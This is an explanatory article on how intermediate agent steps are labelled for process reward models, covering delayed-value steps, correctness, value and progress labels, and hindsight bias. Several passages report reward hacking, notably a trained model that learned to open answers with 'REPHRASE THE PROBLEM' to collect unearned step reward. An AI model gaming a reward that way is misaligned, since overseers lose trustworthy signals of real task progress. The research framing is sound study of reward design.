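# Labelling intermediate actions whose value appears only later when training on step-level rewards

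## Step-level rewards and the problem of delayed value

A step-level reward scores a single step of a task, whereas an ordinary reward scores only the finished result. Developers use step-level rewards to train and steer AI systems built on large language models, which work through a task in many steps, such as lines of algebra, web searches or computer commands. Before a model can learn to score steps, a person, another model or an automatic procedure has to label examples of good and bad steps.

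Many steps are easy to label. A line of arithmetic, for example, can be checked on its own. Other steps help or harm in ways that only become clear later. The system may learn from a failed command how a file is laid out, a search that finds nothing may still have been worth making, and an unnoticed mistake may make the answer wrong ten steps later. These are delayed-value steps, and the step and its immediate result don't give a labeller enough information to judge them.

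### Basic terms

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe the standard setup in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment. It may observe part of that environment before each action and may receive a reward afterwards. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training aims to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole task. With language models, the policy is the model itself. In a data-analysis task, for example, the model writes code, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads the output before writing more.

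A step is one unit of the agent's work that receives its own label. In written mathematics, it is usually a line of reasoning. For agents, the boundary between steps is partly a matter of choice. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of data-analysis agents, treats the agent's reasoning, the action it takes and the environment's response as a single step. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps and responses in one attempt, and a prefix is the part of the trajectory up to a given step.

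A reward model produces the scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares it to the part of the environment that hands out rewards in classical reinforcement learning, except that developers build the reward model themselves and train it on human preferences. The two main types are outcome reward models, which score the finished attempt, and process reward models (PRMs), which score individual steps. *VeriGate* (2026) writes an outcome reward as R(x, y), where x is the task and y is the complete response. This reward often depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A process reward takes the task, the prefix and the next step as inputs.

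Outcome rewards are hard to game when the answer checker is trustworthy, but they do not directly show which steps helped. Process rewards provide that information at every step, but they come from learned models. *VeriGate* lists the usual faults of such models: they can be biased, poorly calibrated, and open to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to earn high scores without doing the task better.

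### A seven-step example

Suppose an agent must report average sales by region from a file it has not seen. In one region, every row is missing a value in some column the task does not need.

| Step | Action | Immediate result | What becomes clear later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guesses a column name | Error: no such column | The error led the agent to look at the file's layout |
| 2 | Lists the columns | The column names | Every later calculation relies on them |
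| 3 | Drops rows with missing values | A smaller table, no error | One region has vanished |
| 4 | Opens a second file | The file opens normally | Nothing in it is of use |
| 5 | Computes the averages | A table of averages | The table is one region short |
| 6 | Notices that the row count is wrong and restores the rows | The full table | The missing region is back |
| 7 | Recomputes and reports | A second table of averages | The answer is correct |

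The final answer is right, so an outcome reward gives this attempt full marks. That reward does not distinguish step 3, which deleted a region, from step 6, which restored it.

When feedback arrives only at the end, it is hard to tell which of the many earlier actions deserve credit or blame. This is called the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and define it as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

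When training ignores the problem, every step of an attempt can get the same credit. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the policy attempts the same task several times, and each attempt is scored as its own reward minus the group's average. If two of four attempts at the sales task succeed, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the average is 0.5. Every step of a successful attempt then receives +0.5, including the deletion in step 3, and every step of a failed attempt receives −0.5, even if six of its seven steps were sound. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, finds this crude method tolerable for short trajectories but increasingly uninformative for long ones. Zhang includes process reward models among the remedies because scoring each step is one way to divide the credit.

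### Two uses of step scores

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of these models into two groups. One is training, in which the step scores serve as rewards, alone or combined with the outcome, and the policy shifts towards the kinds of step that score well. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, weight the average of an attempt's step scores and the outcome equally in the total reward.

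The second use selects among the policy's attempts without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy makes N attempts and the system keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), whose PRM800K dataset made human step labels common, used this test to evaluate its reward models. Other systems apply the scores during an attempt and abandon unpromising branches early.

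A single wrong score can matter a good deal, depending on how the system combines the scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Suppose a reward model gives the sales attempt 0.95 on six steps and 0.1 on the failed guess in step 1. The product is about 0.07. A rival attempt that scores 0.8 on each of seven steps has a product of about 0.21 and ranks higher, whether or not its answer is right. If the scores are averaged instead, the sales attempt ranks higher, with 0.83 against 0.80. Multiplication suits a written proof, where one false line can invalidate the rest, but it suits an agent's trajectory much less well if the low score belongs to a harmless probe.

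In training, the same wrong score causes a different problem, because the policy learns to avoid or repeat the step in tasks that the labeller never saw.

### Four cases of delayed value

The sales example contains four cases that are easy to mislabel: a failed probe that gives useful information (step 1), a reasonable probe that yields nothing (step 4), a silent error (step 3) and a repaired error (steps 3 and 6).

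Step 1 ends in an error message. The agent had never seen the file, and it learned from the error that its guess about the layout was wrong. It then looked the layout up. A labeller who sees only the command and the message has good reason to mark the step down, because the command failed and the task is no further along. Qiu and colleagues call such failures grounding errors. They give a real case in which an agent tried to inspect a data file, asked for a column named "dataset" and got an error because the file had none. When they collected such steps from attempts that ended in correct answers, existing process reward models often scored them as low as fatal mistakes.

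Qiu and colleagues explain the value of such a step by splitting its reward into progress towards the goal and information gain. Information gain measures how much the new observation changes beliefs about the hidden environment. Step 1 makes no progress but yields some information.

That argument does not justify every failed command. The agent could have listed the columns first, just as easily, and learned more. A crash caused by a typo reveals a mistake in the agent's code but gives no information about the file. To a labeller, the immediate results look much alike. *AdaPRA* (2026), which ran the reward model of Qiu and colleagues on agents doing longer data-science tasks, reports that most of its zero scores flagged an error in the code or analysis, such as a script that fails to run or a reference to a file that does not exist. Some failures of that sort are careless mistakes and some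 are probes, and a labeller needs to know what the agent already knew to tell them apart.

Step 4 is difficult to label for a different reason. The second file opens without error, but its contents have no bearing on the question. A labeller may approve the step because it ran cleanly or call it a waste because the contents were useless. Whether the file was a sensible place to look depends instead on the task, the file's name and what the agent had already ruled out. If the file had held a table matching store codes to regions, the same action would have looked clever.

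Written definitions do not remove doubt about how to label an action. Under the labelling instructions in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an action is exploratory if it is a reasonable probe that, for example, rules out a plausible branch, and noisy if it produces no useful information. Opening a file that turns out to contain nothing relevant fits either description, depending on whether learning this counts as useful information. Waiting to see what follows may help. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgentProcessBench* that the usefulness of many such steps becomes evident only through their downstream effects.

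The labeller is likely to rate step 3 too highly, because dropping incomplete rows is routine, the command runs without errors, and the resulting table looks tidier. To notice that regions are missing, the labeller would have to compare the regions before and after the step, or wait for the averages in step 5 and know how many regions to expect.

Qiu and colleagues use the term "silent error" for a logical flaw that produces a wrong result without triggering an error message. In one of their examples, an agent reports that it has drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around some proposed roads and saved the map. The code ran and the system confirmed the save, so a process reward model marked the step correct, but the zone was missing from the map. Qiu and colleagues attribute such misses to the fact that most reward models read the code and its printed output as text, without opening the file or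 rerunning anything.

The fourth case is the repair in step 6, which can look like backtracking when seen alone, because the agent throws away a cleaned table and puts the incomplete rows back. Step 7 then runs the same calculation as step 5, so a labeller looking for wasted effort might mark it as a repeat, even though it produces the correct answer. Only a labeller who has spotted the error in step 3 can see that step 6 is the most valuable move in the attempt. The repair also makes step 3 harder to label, because deleting the rows was a mistake when the agent did it but in the end added only a few steps.

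A grader can misjudge steps even when it sees the whole trajectory. Fan and colleagues describe a customer-service conversation in which an airline passenger claims to be a Gold member and asks for compensation. The agent offers $50 without checking the claim. In its next step, it looks up the passenger's record, which lists a regular membership, and it then raises the discrepancy. The human annotators marked the offer as wrong and every other step as right. Two language models graded the same conversation. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview approved every step, including the offer. GPT-5.2 caught the offer but kept penalising the agent after the repair, faulting three later steps that the annotators had approved.

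### Why tool use is harder than mathematics

Researchers developed step labels largely on mathematics problems, where the difficulties above also arise. Lightman and colleagues note that a single logical error is enough to derail a much longer solution. Labelling is harder for agents that use tools, mainly for two reasons.

First, actions can have irreversible effects. Someone who finds a false line in a proof can replace it, but Fan and colleagues point out that an agent may have sent a mistaken email or deleted an essential file by the time anyone notices. In the sales example, step 6 can restore the rows only because the original file still exists. If step 3 had saved the reduced table over the original, its immediate result could have looked the same to a labeller, but the region's rows would have been lost for good. So the seriousness of a mistake can depend on facts about the environment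 that don't appear in the step.

The second is that the agent does not know its environment at the start. A mathematics problem normally contains everything the solver needs. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent working with a database sees only the results of its queries, never the whole database, so it has to learn by trying. An action that looks poor afterwards may therefore have been the best one available. Zhang argues that a sound method of assigning credit should distinguish bad decisions from unavoidable gaps in information and from deliberate attempts to gather information, and finds that most current methods do not.

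A labeller can often check an algebraic manipulation in isolation, whereas the merit of a search query depends on what the search returns. Agents' trajectories also tend to be long. By Zhang's figures, a school-level mathematics problem takes 3 to 10 reasoning steps and a hard competition problem takes 20 to 100. Agents that repair software take from 20 to more than 100 turns, each with its own response from the environment, and in one reported set-up they averaged about 64. In an attempt of that length, a mistake in the third turn may not become apparent until sixty turns later.

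## Three things a step label can measure: correctness, value and progress

Labellers can mean different things when they call a step good. A correctness label records whether the step contains a mistake. A value label records how likely the attempt is to succeed from that point, and a progress label records how much the step changed that likelihood. The three labels match on many ordinary steps but often differ on steps whose value appears only later, so the choice of label affects what a reward model learns.

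### Definitions

Whether a step is correct depends on the step and what came before it, not on what happens later. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a reasoning step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the earlier steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) labels a correct step 1 and a wrong step 0. Its reward model estimates the probability of each label from the task and the steps so far.

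The definition of a correct step becomes unclear after the first mistake. If one line gives 12 where it should give 10, and the next line doubles it to 24, the doubling is sound but the result is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues avoid this by training only on the position of the first error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the prefix instead of the single step, so every prefix that contains an error counts as wrong.

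Value is the probability that a given policy will finish the task successfully. It depends on the state, s, which in written reasoning is simply the prefix. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, use the standard quantities from reinforcement learning, which for a task with a right or wrong answer are:

- Q(s, a) = the probability of success if the policy takes action a in state s and then continues as usual
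- V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy might take in state s, weighted by how often it takes them
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step's progress is its advantage, A(s, a). If a policy succeeds 60% of the time from some state and 75% of the time after a particular step, that step has a value of 0.75 and progress of +0.15.

In written mathematics, each new state is the old text plus one more step, so V(s) equals the Q of the previous step, and progress is the change in the chance of success from one step to the next. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to agents by assuming that an action in a given state always has the same result. On a live website, the same action can have different results. Q then averages over everything the site might return, so it can differ from the value of the next state, which depends on what the site did return.

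When the formula holds, the progress of all the steps adds up to the final outcome minus the starting value. An attempt that starts with a 0.6 chance of success and succeeds has a total progress of +0.4, whichever steps it took.

A step's value also depends on which model continues from it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines success probability as the chance that a particular language model succeeds when it continues from the partial answer. The same step can have a different value under a different model. Progress also depends on the model, but correctness does not.

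### Three hard cases

The invented numbers below illustrate how far the labels can diverge. The difficult opening appears twice, once for a weak policy and once for a strong one.

| Step | Correct? | Chance before, V | Chance after, Q | Progress, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation that the policy usually repairs | No | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Difficult opening, weak policy | Yes | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
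| Difficult opening, strong policy | Yes | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| True remark that changes nothing | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The wrong calculation has a higher value than the true remark because the policy repairs it 80% of the time. Its progress is negative here, but if the same mistake were part of a better approach and the chance of success before the step had been 0.50, its progress would be +0.30.

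The opening is equally correct in both rows. It counts as a setback for the weak policy, which rarely completes it and would do slightly better with its usual approach, but as a large gain for the strong policy.

In one experiment, Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step partly by its value under a second policy, and the model in training learned to open its answers with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line didn't change the chance of success, but it earned a reward because that chance was already above zero. A progress label would have given it almost no reward.

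### How delay affects each label

Whether a step is correct does not depend on later events, though the evidence may appear only later. In the sales example, the deletion in step 3 was wrong as soon as the agent made it, although only later steps exposed the error. Correctness does not measure delayed benefits, since a useful search and a pointless one can both be free of error.

Value depends on what the policy will do next, so a labeller has to predict that or sample continuations and count the successes. A step containing a silent error gets a higher value the more often the policy notices such errors. Value also includes the benefit of earlier steps. When the sales agent opens a useless second file, its chance of success stays high because it already knows the columns it needs.

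Progress measures the change a step makes, separate from that history. Suppose the sales agent's chance of success is 0.80 before it drops the rows, 0.40 afterwards and 0.95 once it has restored them. If the steps in between change nothing, the deletion scores −0.40 and the repair +0.55. The labeller now needs two good estimates for each step, one before and one after it, instead of one. The benefit of a probe depends on whether the policy can use the result. If the policy never changes course after an error message, the failed guess at a column name brings no progress, even if the message was informative.

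### Should a label depend on the policy?

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that a step's label should not depend on the policy, because the trajectory itself settles whether the step is correct. They conclude that labels based on a policy's chance of success are noisy, since these change with the policy. Such labels reward wrong steps that the policy later repairs and penalise correct steps when the policy fails afterwards.

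Xie and colleagues found that the quality of step labels depends heavily on which policy generates the continuations. They used seven models to label the same human-labelled mathematics steps, counting a step as correct if any sampled continuation reached the right answer. Agreement with the human labels, measured by F1 score (from 0 to 1), ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters produced the best labels, while a general model with 32 billion scored only 0.55. The researchers then used another model to discount continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step. This raised the score of the generator with the lowest agreement from 0.52 to 0.69, which suggests that later repairs caused much of the disagreement.

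The premises are hard to fault, but the conclusion also requires that a process reward should measure correctness. Setlur and colleagues reject that, arguing that search and training aim to reach correct final answers and that step rewards matter only as a means to that end. A correct step may contribute nothing, and a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach the answer. On this view, the reward should measure how much a step raises the chance of a correct final answer.

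This argument depends on the final answer being a good enough measure of the work. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. A student learning from a solution or an engineer relying on a derivation needs the steps to be right as well, so for them a wrong step is a mistake even if the model usually still reaches the correct answer.

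### Why progress needs a second policy

Setlur and colleagues call their reward models process advantage verifiers because the models predict progress. The researchers prefer progress to plain value partly because of beam search, which extends several partial attempts at once and keeps only the most promising. Suppose a step in one attempt lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.65, while a step in another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. A search guided by value ranks the first attempt higher, even though its latest step made success less likely. Adding progress to the score makes the search more likely to keep the second attempt.

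Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a separate policy, the prover, rather than under the policy in training, which they call the base policy. Standard training methods already compute the base policy's advantages from the outcome reward, so adding them again as step rewards leads to the same updates. A weak base policy also fails from almost any starting point, so its progress is close to zero on most steps. A step's combined score is Q under the base policy plus a weighted A under the prover.

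A very strong prover is no use either, because it can succeed from almost any prefix, good or bad. One way to build a prover is to let the base policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is any. If the base policy succeeds with probability q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose the base policy succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. With K = 4, the prover succeeds 34% and 76% of the time, so the gap widens from 20 percentage points to 42. With K = 32, it succeeds 97% and nearly 100% of the time, so the gap almost disappears.

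The experiments fit this account. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 gave better search results than K = 2 or K = 32. A 27-billion-parameter model benefited more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from one its own size. So the prover doesn't have to be better than the base policy, but it must respond differently to good and bad steps. Setlur and colleagues also prove that the prover's preferences must not conflict too strongly with the base policy's.

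Across three model sizes, beam search with the combined score was at least 8% more accurate than ranking finished attempts with an outcome reward model. Adding the prover's progress also made search about eight times as compute-efficient as using value alone, a comparison more relevant to the choice of label. All these tests used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) later strengthened the case against using value as the reward. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, they proved that maximising total progress under any prover has the same optimum as training on the outcome, whereas maximising total value can lead to a worse policy.

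For example, suppose a safe opening gives a weak prover a 0.9 chance of success, which nothing later changes. A difficult opening gives it a 0.1 chance, but the right second step then makes success certain. The values add up to 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 on the safe route and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 on the difficult one, so value rewards favour the safe route even though it fails one time in ten. If the starting value is 0.5, total progress is +0.4 on the safe route and +0.5 on the difficult one, so progress rewards favour the difficult route. The difficult opening still scores −0.4, but the second step more than offsets this with +0.9.

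The choice of prover still matters despite this result. Jia and colleagues' guarantee allows for errors in the estimated progress, and the possible loss grows with the number of steps. When a prover succeeds almost everywhere, the true differences between steps are so small that modest errors can hide them.

### When correctness and value agree

Li and Li (2024), in *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, set out conditions under which correctness labels and value labels match. They define value under an ideal policy instead of the current one. They assume that this policy will usually follow a correct prefix with another correct step, and that it is more likely to reach the answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one. They prove that, under these assumptions, value rises with each correct step, drops sharply at the first mistake and falls further with each later wrong step.

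Their derivation also gives the size of each rise, which is the chance that the policy would have got the step wrong multiplied by the difference in value between a correct and a wrong prefix. Suppose the policy gets a step wrong 20% of the time, and succeeds 90% of the time after a correct step and 30% after a wrong one. Its chance of success is 78% before the step and 90% after a correct one, a rise of 12 percentage points. The rise is zero for a true remark that the policy would never get wrong.

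If correct prefixes always led to correct steps and wrong prefixes to wrong ones, every correct step would have a value of 1 and every wrong step a value of 0, so correctness labels and value labels would be identical. But a mistake that the policy repairs 80% of the time has a value well above 0.

Li and Li tested the assumptions using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in place of the ideal policy. They sampled 32 continuations from each step of 256 mathematics solutions. The estimated value was generally above 0.5 after correct steps and below 0.15 after wrong ones, so this model seldom recovered from a mistake. Value becomes a less reliable sign of correctness as a policy checks and revises its own work more often.

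The reward model PQM learns to rank steps instead of classifying each one separately, with a margin that keeps correct steps well above wrong ones. In one algebra solution, the fourth step omitted a minus sign. PQM's score fell from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while a conventional classifier's fell only from 0.85 to 0.63. When the models chose among 128 solutions to each problem in a mathematics test, PQM raised accuracy from the classifier's 39.8% to 51.4% on solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On solutions by two weaker models, the gain was two to three percentage points.

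### Promise and progress in agents

Agents raise a further problem for correctness labels. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then returns with the back button. The click was a poor choice but did little harm, so labelling it "incorrect" is not very informative. They propose scoring agents' steps on promise and progress, which are their names for Q and A.

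To show why progress matters, they describe an agent that must log in before it can post a comment. To do so, it has to leave the page with the comment box and open the login page. The example is a good argument against judging steps by how close the agent looks to its goal. It is a weaker argument against labelling steps by value, because a policy that knows how to log in still has a high chance of success from the login page.

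Their reward model gives each step a single score, its predicted promise. Progress is the change in promise from the previous step, and the training loss penalises errors in it separately from errors in promise itself. Progress is measured under the agent's own policy, without a separate prover. Removing the progress penalty made the results worse under every sampling strategy they tried.

Xi and colleagues compared the model with a value-only reward model on three tasks, using a small Qwen model as the agent and a wide beam search. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their model scored 76.0 and the value-only model scored 54.5. On TextCraft, where the agent crafts items from a Minecraft recipe list, the scores were 56.7 and 44.3. They were almost equal on BabyAI, a grid world, at 89.8 and 89.1. The value-only model also got its labels by a different method, so the removal test isolates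 the effect of progress better than these comparisons do. The tasks were also short, with a limit of 6 steps on WebShop and 20 on the other two.

### Objections to both kinds of label

Supporters of progress labels can object that correctness labels stop being useful after the first mistake. If every prefix containing an error counts as wrong, the sales agent's repair and its correct final answer get the same label as the deletion. Correctness labels also give full credit to true statements that don't advance the task. Gadetsky and colleagues found that a reward model trained on human correctness labels was prone to rapid reward hacking. But their own model, which also predicts correctness but learns without human labels, had this problem less often, so the choice of target cannot fully explain the hacking.

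The main objection to value and progress is that they can reward real mistakes. Progress is also weaker because it requires scores that mean the same thing at different points in an attempt. *Know What You Don't Know* found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of eventual success. If all the scores at one point are too high by a similar amount, they still rank competing attempts correctly, but if the error changes from step to step, subtracting one score from the next produces false progress.

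*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) measured a drift of this kind in coding agents. A model graded 500 unfinished attempts at software problems against a rubric. Its average score rose from 0.43 at step 10 to 0.85 at step 100, although the final results of the attempts did not change. If the score were used to measure progress, the average attempt would receive 0.42 in unearned credit. The paper concludes that the score is suitable for comparing attempts at the same step but not as a general process reward.

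Random error is also a problem. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to estimate both the chance of success and how reliable that estimate is. Using both numbers to choose among 16 attempts improved average accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 points over a standard model. This helps with noisy estimates, but it does not solve the problem Xie and colleagues raise, since even a perfectly measured value can be high after a wrong step.

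Progress seems to come closer to step quality than value does. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) tested several kinds of label on PRMBench, which rates step judgments on nine aspects of quality. Its own labels, which favour steps that move a model towards the known answer, scored 11% above progress labels and 22% above value labels. Progress labels therefore beat value labels on a test that doesn't involve picking winning attempts. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses progress to detect errors, calling a step correct when the change in score across it passes a threshold, though a repairable mistake in a promising approach could still be labelled correct.

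Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that human correctness labels worked best for locating errors, while value labels from sampled continuations worked best for choosing among eight finished attempts.

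## Judging a step before or after its consequences are known

Whether a label records correctness, value or progress, it depends on the evidence the labeller uses. A foresight label is based only on what the agent knew when it took the step, while a hindsight label is based on the whole trajectory, including what the step led to. If an agent looks for a missing contract in the most likely archive and doesn't find it, the search would get a good foresight label but might get a lower hindsight label because it contributed nothing to the final answer.

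A labeller may also judge a step after seeing only its immediate result, such as an error message or a page of search results. The labeller then knows more than the agent did when it acted, but not whether the result mattered later.

### What the labeller and the reward model see

A labeller can read a finished attempt from beginning to end, but a reward model that guides an agent during an attempt has to score each step before the later steps exist. If the model is used to approve actions before the agent carries them out, it also has to score them without their results.

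The table compares AgentProcessBench, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, with two models. Qiu and colleagues built one of them, DataPRM, a reward model for data-analysis agents. *Agent-Editing World Model* presents the other, AEWM.

| System | What the judging model sees | Treatment of later events |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | The whole trajectory | Visible, but the instructions forbid hindsight |
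| DataPRM | The history, the current step and its immediate result | Hidden |
| AEWM | The history and the proposed step, before it runs | Hidden from the model, but used to produce its training labels |

A labeller can use later evidence to find a mistake and still judge the step by what the agent knew at the time. In the airline conversation, for example, the later lookup helps the labeller notice that the agent made an offer before checking the passenger's claim. That would have been a mistake even if the record had confirmed the claim.

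Fan and colleagues give judging models the complete trajectory but instruct them to judge each step strictly on the information available at that point. This conflicts with another rule in the same prompt, under which a wrong statement may count as neutral if nothing later relies on it but otherwise counts as wrong. A model can't apply that rule without reading ahead. The human annotators also worked from complete trajectories, and saw labels suggested by three language models as well as the official solutions, although they were instructed to verify every step independently.

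### A probe with an uncertain result

Foresight and hindsight labels can disagree even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose an agent with a 0.4 chance of success is considering a probe. Half the time, the probe finds something useful and raises the chance to 0.9. Otherwise, it wastes some effort and lowers the chance to 0.3.

- Chance of success after the probe, on average: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6
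- Expected progress: 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2
- Realised progress: +0.5 or −0.1

The probe always gets a positive foresight label, because its expected progress is positive, but it gets a positive hindsight label only half the time if that label is based on realised progress.

Suppose a reward model has to predict the hindsight label from the prefix and the proposed probe. Its input is identical in the good and bad cases, so over many such probes it can't predict the sign of realised progress correctly more than 50% of the time, even with more training data or a larger model. A model that also received the immediate result could get every case right if it could distinguish useful results from useless ones.

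If a step turns out well with probability p, the best possible accuracy in predicting its label from the prefix alone is the larger of p and 1 − p. Suppose a test has 1,000 steps. The prefix settles the label for 800, and the other 200 are probes that are equally likely to turn out well or badly. A perfect forecaster would get 900 right on average. The other 100 would look like misclassified steps, but these errors arise because the label depends on outcomes that the prefix doesn't determine.

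Hindsight labels can still teach a model to forecast well if they record how much progress a step led to. A model trained to minimise squared error on these amounts would learn to predict the probe's average, +0.2. If the labels record only "good" or "bad", the model learns that the probe is equally likely to help or hurt, but not that the gain is five times the loss.

The problem is worse for steps that usually fail but occasionally help a lot. Suppose a different probe raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.95 one time in five and lowers it to 0.35 otherwise. Its expected progress is +0.07, so it is worth trying, but four in five of its hindsight labels are negative. A classifier that predicts the most common label would always label it negative.

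### How AEWM learns to forecast from hindsight labels

AEWM reads the history and an agent's proposed reasoning and action, then labels the proposal critical, exploratory or noisy before the agent carries it out. Critical actions are on the direct path to the solution, such as finding the decisive source or applying the fix that works. Exploratory actions are useful for investigating but are not on that path, and noisy actions add little or nothing.

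The training labels are assigned in hindsight. AEWM's developers collected attempts by two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5, at web research, command-line work and software construction, and kept only the successful ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then annotated them. It first read each attempt as a whole and summarised its turning points and wasted effort. It then labelled the actions one at a time, with the summary, the outcome and the full trajectory in view. With each label, it wrote a short justification that could cite later events and a longer rationale that could not cite them.

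The annotator's instructions for command-line tasks include a removal test. An action is critical if the attempt would have lacked a necessary change, diagnosis or check without it. It is noisy if removing it would not have harmed the solution or lost any useful information about alternatives. If the annotator can't decide between exploratory and noisy, it chooses exploratory only when the result materially narrowed the agent's next decision.

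The longer rationale must read as if it were written before the action. It states the current goal, what the agent knows, what is missing and what the action is likely to contribute, then justifies the label that the annotator chose knowing what happened afterwards. The instructions forbid phrases such as "later" and "the observation shows". AEWM learns to produce this rationale and the label from only the history and the proposed action.

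DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each action three times. Actions with unanimous labels formed a high-confidence pool, while those with only a majority label could still be used in an earlier, broader stage of training. The same model then checked the examples, rejecting any with a wrong label or a rationale that leaked later events. It also scored each rationale from 0 to 4 on five qualities, such as whether it relied on the history and supported the label, and an example needed at least 3 on every quality. The final stage of training used 60,000 labelled actions.

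*Agent-Editing World Model* acknowledges that each label describes one observed continuation, not the action's value across all possible futures. In the probe example, the annotator would label a successful probe critical or exploratory but might label an unsuccessful one noisy, even though AEWM would see the same input in both cases. An unsuccessful probe that ruled out a plausible alternative would still count as exploratory, so having this middle label reduces the dependence on luck.

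Using only successful attempts lets the annotator compare each action with a known route to the solution. It also means that AEWM gets no examples of mistakes that made an attempt fail, although it has to judge actions in attempts that may fail. The successful attempts were not necessarily efficient, as the annotator labelled 60% of the web-research actions noisy.

In its developers' test on 3,000 actions, AEWM achieved a macro-F1 of 70.5%. Macro-F1 gives the three labels equal weight and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. The best of five general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%, and the others scored between 45.1% and 55.3%. All the models received only the history and the proposed action.

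AEWM did best on noisy actions, with an F1 score of 81.1%, and worst on exploratory ones, with 62.3%. More than four in ten of the actions it classified as exploratory had a different label. Its macro-F1 was lower on web research (60.9%) than on software construction (77.8%). Unpredictable search results may be one reason, but the developers did not test this.

### How much of AEWM's lead reflects the annotator's conventions?

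DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled both the training data and the test set, using the same definitions. AEWM was trained on many thousands of examples of how this annotator distinguishes a useful second check from a redundant one, while the general-purpose models had only written definitions. Some of AEWM's 10.6-point lead therefore probably comes from training on the same annotator's labels.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro labelled each action in the test three times with access to what happened afterwards, and gave it the same label each time. When it saw just the history and the proposed action, it reproduced those labels only 60.8% of the time.

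The filtering probably made the test easier than real forecasting. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, reviewed the test examples under rules that reject labels that can't be naturally justified from the history. If a sensible probe is labelled "noisy" because it unexpectedly achieved nothing, an honest rationale written beforehand would favour the probe and contradict the label. The audit is likely to remove such cases, leaving fewer surprises in the test than an agent would meet in practice.

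The developers also measured whether AEWM's judgements help agents finish tasks, a test that doesn't depend on the annotator's labels. When AEWM classifies a proposal as noisy, it writes a replacement, and the agent carries that out instead. In a control experiment, the developers kept AEWM's replacements but replaced proposals at random, at the rate AEWM would have replaced them. In another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did both the judging and the rewriting. The same Qwen model was the agent throughout.

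| Task set | No intervention | Random choice | AEWM | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 40.9 | 44.1 | 48.1 | 47.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 37.1 | 40.8 | 48.3 | 45.7 |
| Doc2Repo (software construction) | 42.8 | 43.9 | 48.9 | 46.3 |

AEWM's choices beat random ones by 4.0 to 7.5 points, so its judgements contain some information about which actions help. Its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much smaller on task scores than on label prediction. On web research, AEWM was 10.3 points better at predicting labels, but the agent it guided scored only 0.7 points higher. The two scales are not directly comparable, and the models' replacements also differ in quality. Even so, this pattern is what one would expect if much of AEWM's labelling lead came from convention.

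### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Knowing the ending can bias a labeller who is trying to give a foresight label, but it doesn't bias a hindsight label if the purpose is to record what the step contributed.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, found that people who knew an outcome also overestimated what they would have known without it, and were largely unaware of the effect. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their outcomes. The students rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision turned out well, even though they had all the information available to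 the decision-maker. Those the researchers asked said outcomes should not count.

An annotator with outcome bias would rate a lucky probe too high and an unlucky one too low, while believing that both labels reflected only what the agent knew when it acted.

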